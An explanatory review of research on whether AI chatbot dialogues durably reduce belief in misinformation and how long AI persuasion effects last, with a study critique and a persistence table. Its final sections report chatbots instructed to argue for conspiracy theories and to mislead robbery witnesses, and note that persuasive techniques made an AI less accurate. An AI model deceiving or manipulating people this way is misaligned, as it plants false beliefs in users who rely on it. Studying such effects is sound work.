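An AI can correct someone's mistake without making them better at spotting later ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested for both effects over four weeks. Of the 105 adults they recruited in the United States and Britain, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

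Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate when they used the AI than before they used it. But the researchers had removed six of the original 55 items because the AI misclassified them, so people might gain less from it on news they come across themselves.

Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, which people increasingly accepted as real. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation.

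The tests at the start of each session give less reason for concern. Accuracy on these tests fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues call this the cleaner measure of learning, because participants hadn't yet used the AI that day. If people had lost a skill, they should have done clearly worse at the start of sessions as well as at the end. The researchers acknowledge that the larger drop at the end may partly reflect tiredness or short-lived reliance on the AI.

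The trial had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused either decline. Participants may have lost interest by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. If people without AI had also become 15 points less accurate at the end of the session, the AI would have had no effect. If they had improved by 5 points, the AI would have lowered its users' accuracy by about 20 points. Including a group that practises without AI, as in Trattner's protocol, would distinguish these cases.

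In an exploratory analysis, participants who were better at spotting fakes before using the AI had more conversations in which it asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46). Those whose AI gave the answer at the start tended to do worse (−0.31). Guiding questions may teach people something, but a chatbot may also ask more guiding questions when someone is already reasoning well. In the experiment Trattner describes, people were randomly assigned to see either the evidence or the answer first. A week later, those who saw the evidence first did no better.

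Rani and colleagues also showed participants two items from the previous session again. This could have shown whether corrected beliefs lasted two weeks, but the researchers left the answers to those items out of the analysis.

### Why some changes last longer than others

| Study | What the message or AI tried to change | Delay | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock, all 18 experiments without AI | Political opinions | 10 days | 44% |
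| Coppock, opinion pieces | Policy opinions | 30 days | 50% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Belief in a psychology myth | 2 months | 55% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Choice of candidate | Over 1 month | 26% |
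| Sheen | Support for kidney sales | 18 weeks | 31%, or about 60% in scale points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Except in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, these shares are not clearly higher than those for ordinary messages. The differences between them could have several explanations.

**Evidence.** The AI in the 2024 experiment gave people facts that answered their own reasons, and Coppock's theory predicts that the effects of new information last. Facts also make an AI more persuasive at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, telling the AI to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. In a Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues, an AI arguing for Pierre Poilievre increased the share of people planning to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. An AI told to avoid facts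 increased it by 2.5 points.

But these are immediate effects, and none of the AI studies shows that conversations with more evidence keep a larger share of their effect. Facts also don't fully explain how long the effects last, because GPT-4o's political conversations contained many factual claims and still lost more than half of their effect in a month. A conversation full of factual claims may still inform people poorly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

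**Strength of the original belief.** The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that people return to views they hold strongly. Participants in the 2024 experiment believed their conspiracy theories, yet the change lasted. Sheen expected people to be harder to persuade about free trade than about kidney sales, because their views on trade would be firmer, but found no reliable difference. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* suggests that people may give up new theories more easily because their beliefs haven't hardened. Yet its drops of about 7 points were no larger than the 10.9 points in *Just the Facts*, where people discussed theories they chose themselves.

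Changes in people's choices between candidates faded more than changes in their beliefs about myths and conspiracy theories, and the difference in topic could explain this. After a conversation about an election, people keep encountering arguments for the other side in advertisements, in the news and from friends, while few people hear a new argument that we use only 10% of our brains. Someone who learns that a specific claim is false may also have no reason to reconsider, whereas an opinion about taxes depends on values and the news. These explanations are plausible, but no study randomly assigned people to topics and followed them for the same length of time with the same kind of question.

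The way researchers calculate the share of a belief change that lasts can affect the result as much as any of these differences between subjects. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, 88% of the change remained when the researchers compared people with their own earlier ratings, but only 55% when they compared them with a neutral group. Sheen's 18-week result is 31% when calculated in standard deviations and about 60% when calculated in points. Many of the participants had also answered the same questions several times by the last follow-up, and repeated answering can itself strengthen a change.

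Differences in measurement are therefore a serious alternative to every other explanation of why belief changes about conspiracy theories and about politics seem to last for different lengths of time. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to use the same delay, comparison condition and number of surveys for both.

### When the AI isn't trying to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds in a chosen direction. Participants stated an opinion, and the AI then argued against it or for a particular side. Someone who asks a chatbot how a tax works, or whether a headache is serious, usually wants information and may have no opinion to defend.

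It isn't clear whether that makes lasting changes more or less likely. An assistant that explains several views may shift opinions less than one that argues for a single view. But people who choose their own questions may pay more attention to the answers, and they have less reason to resist an assistant that doesn't seem to be trying to persuade them. They can also return to the subject many times. The climate study suggests repetition helps an effect last through the first week, but it tested only three messages from researchers.

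The persistence ratios come from opinions an AI deliberately changed, so they can't predict how long people will believe an ordinary answer.

The results also give little evidence about how long false beliefs last. The conspiracy experiments tested how long corrections last, and the political ones mostly measured opinions on questions that have no correct answer. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, they corrected its false claims the same day, so they couldn't measure how long the beliefs would have lasted without a correction. The closest evidence is from the experiment in which a chatbot misled witnesses about a robbery, and 64% of the effect remained after a week. That chatbot, too, had instructions to reinforce the errors.
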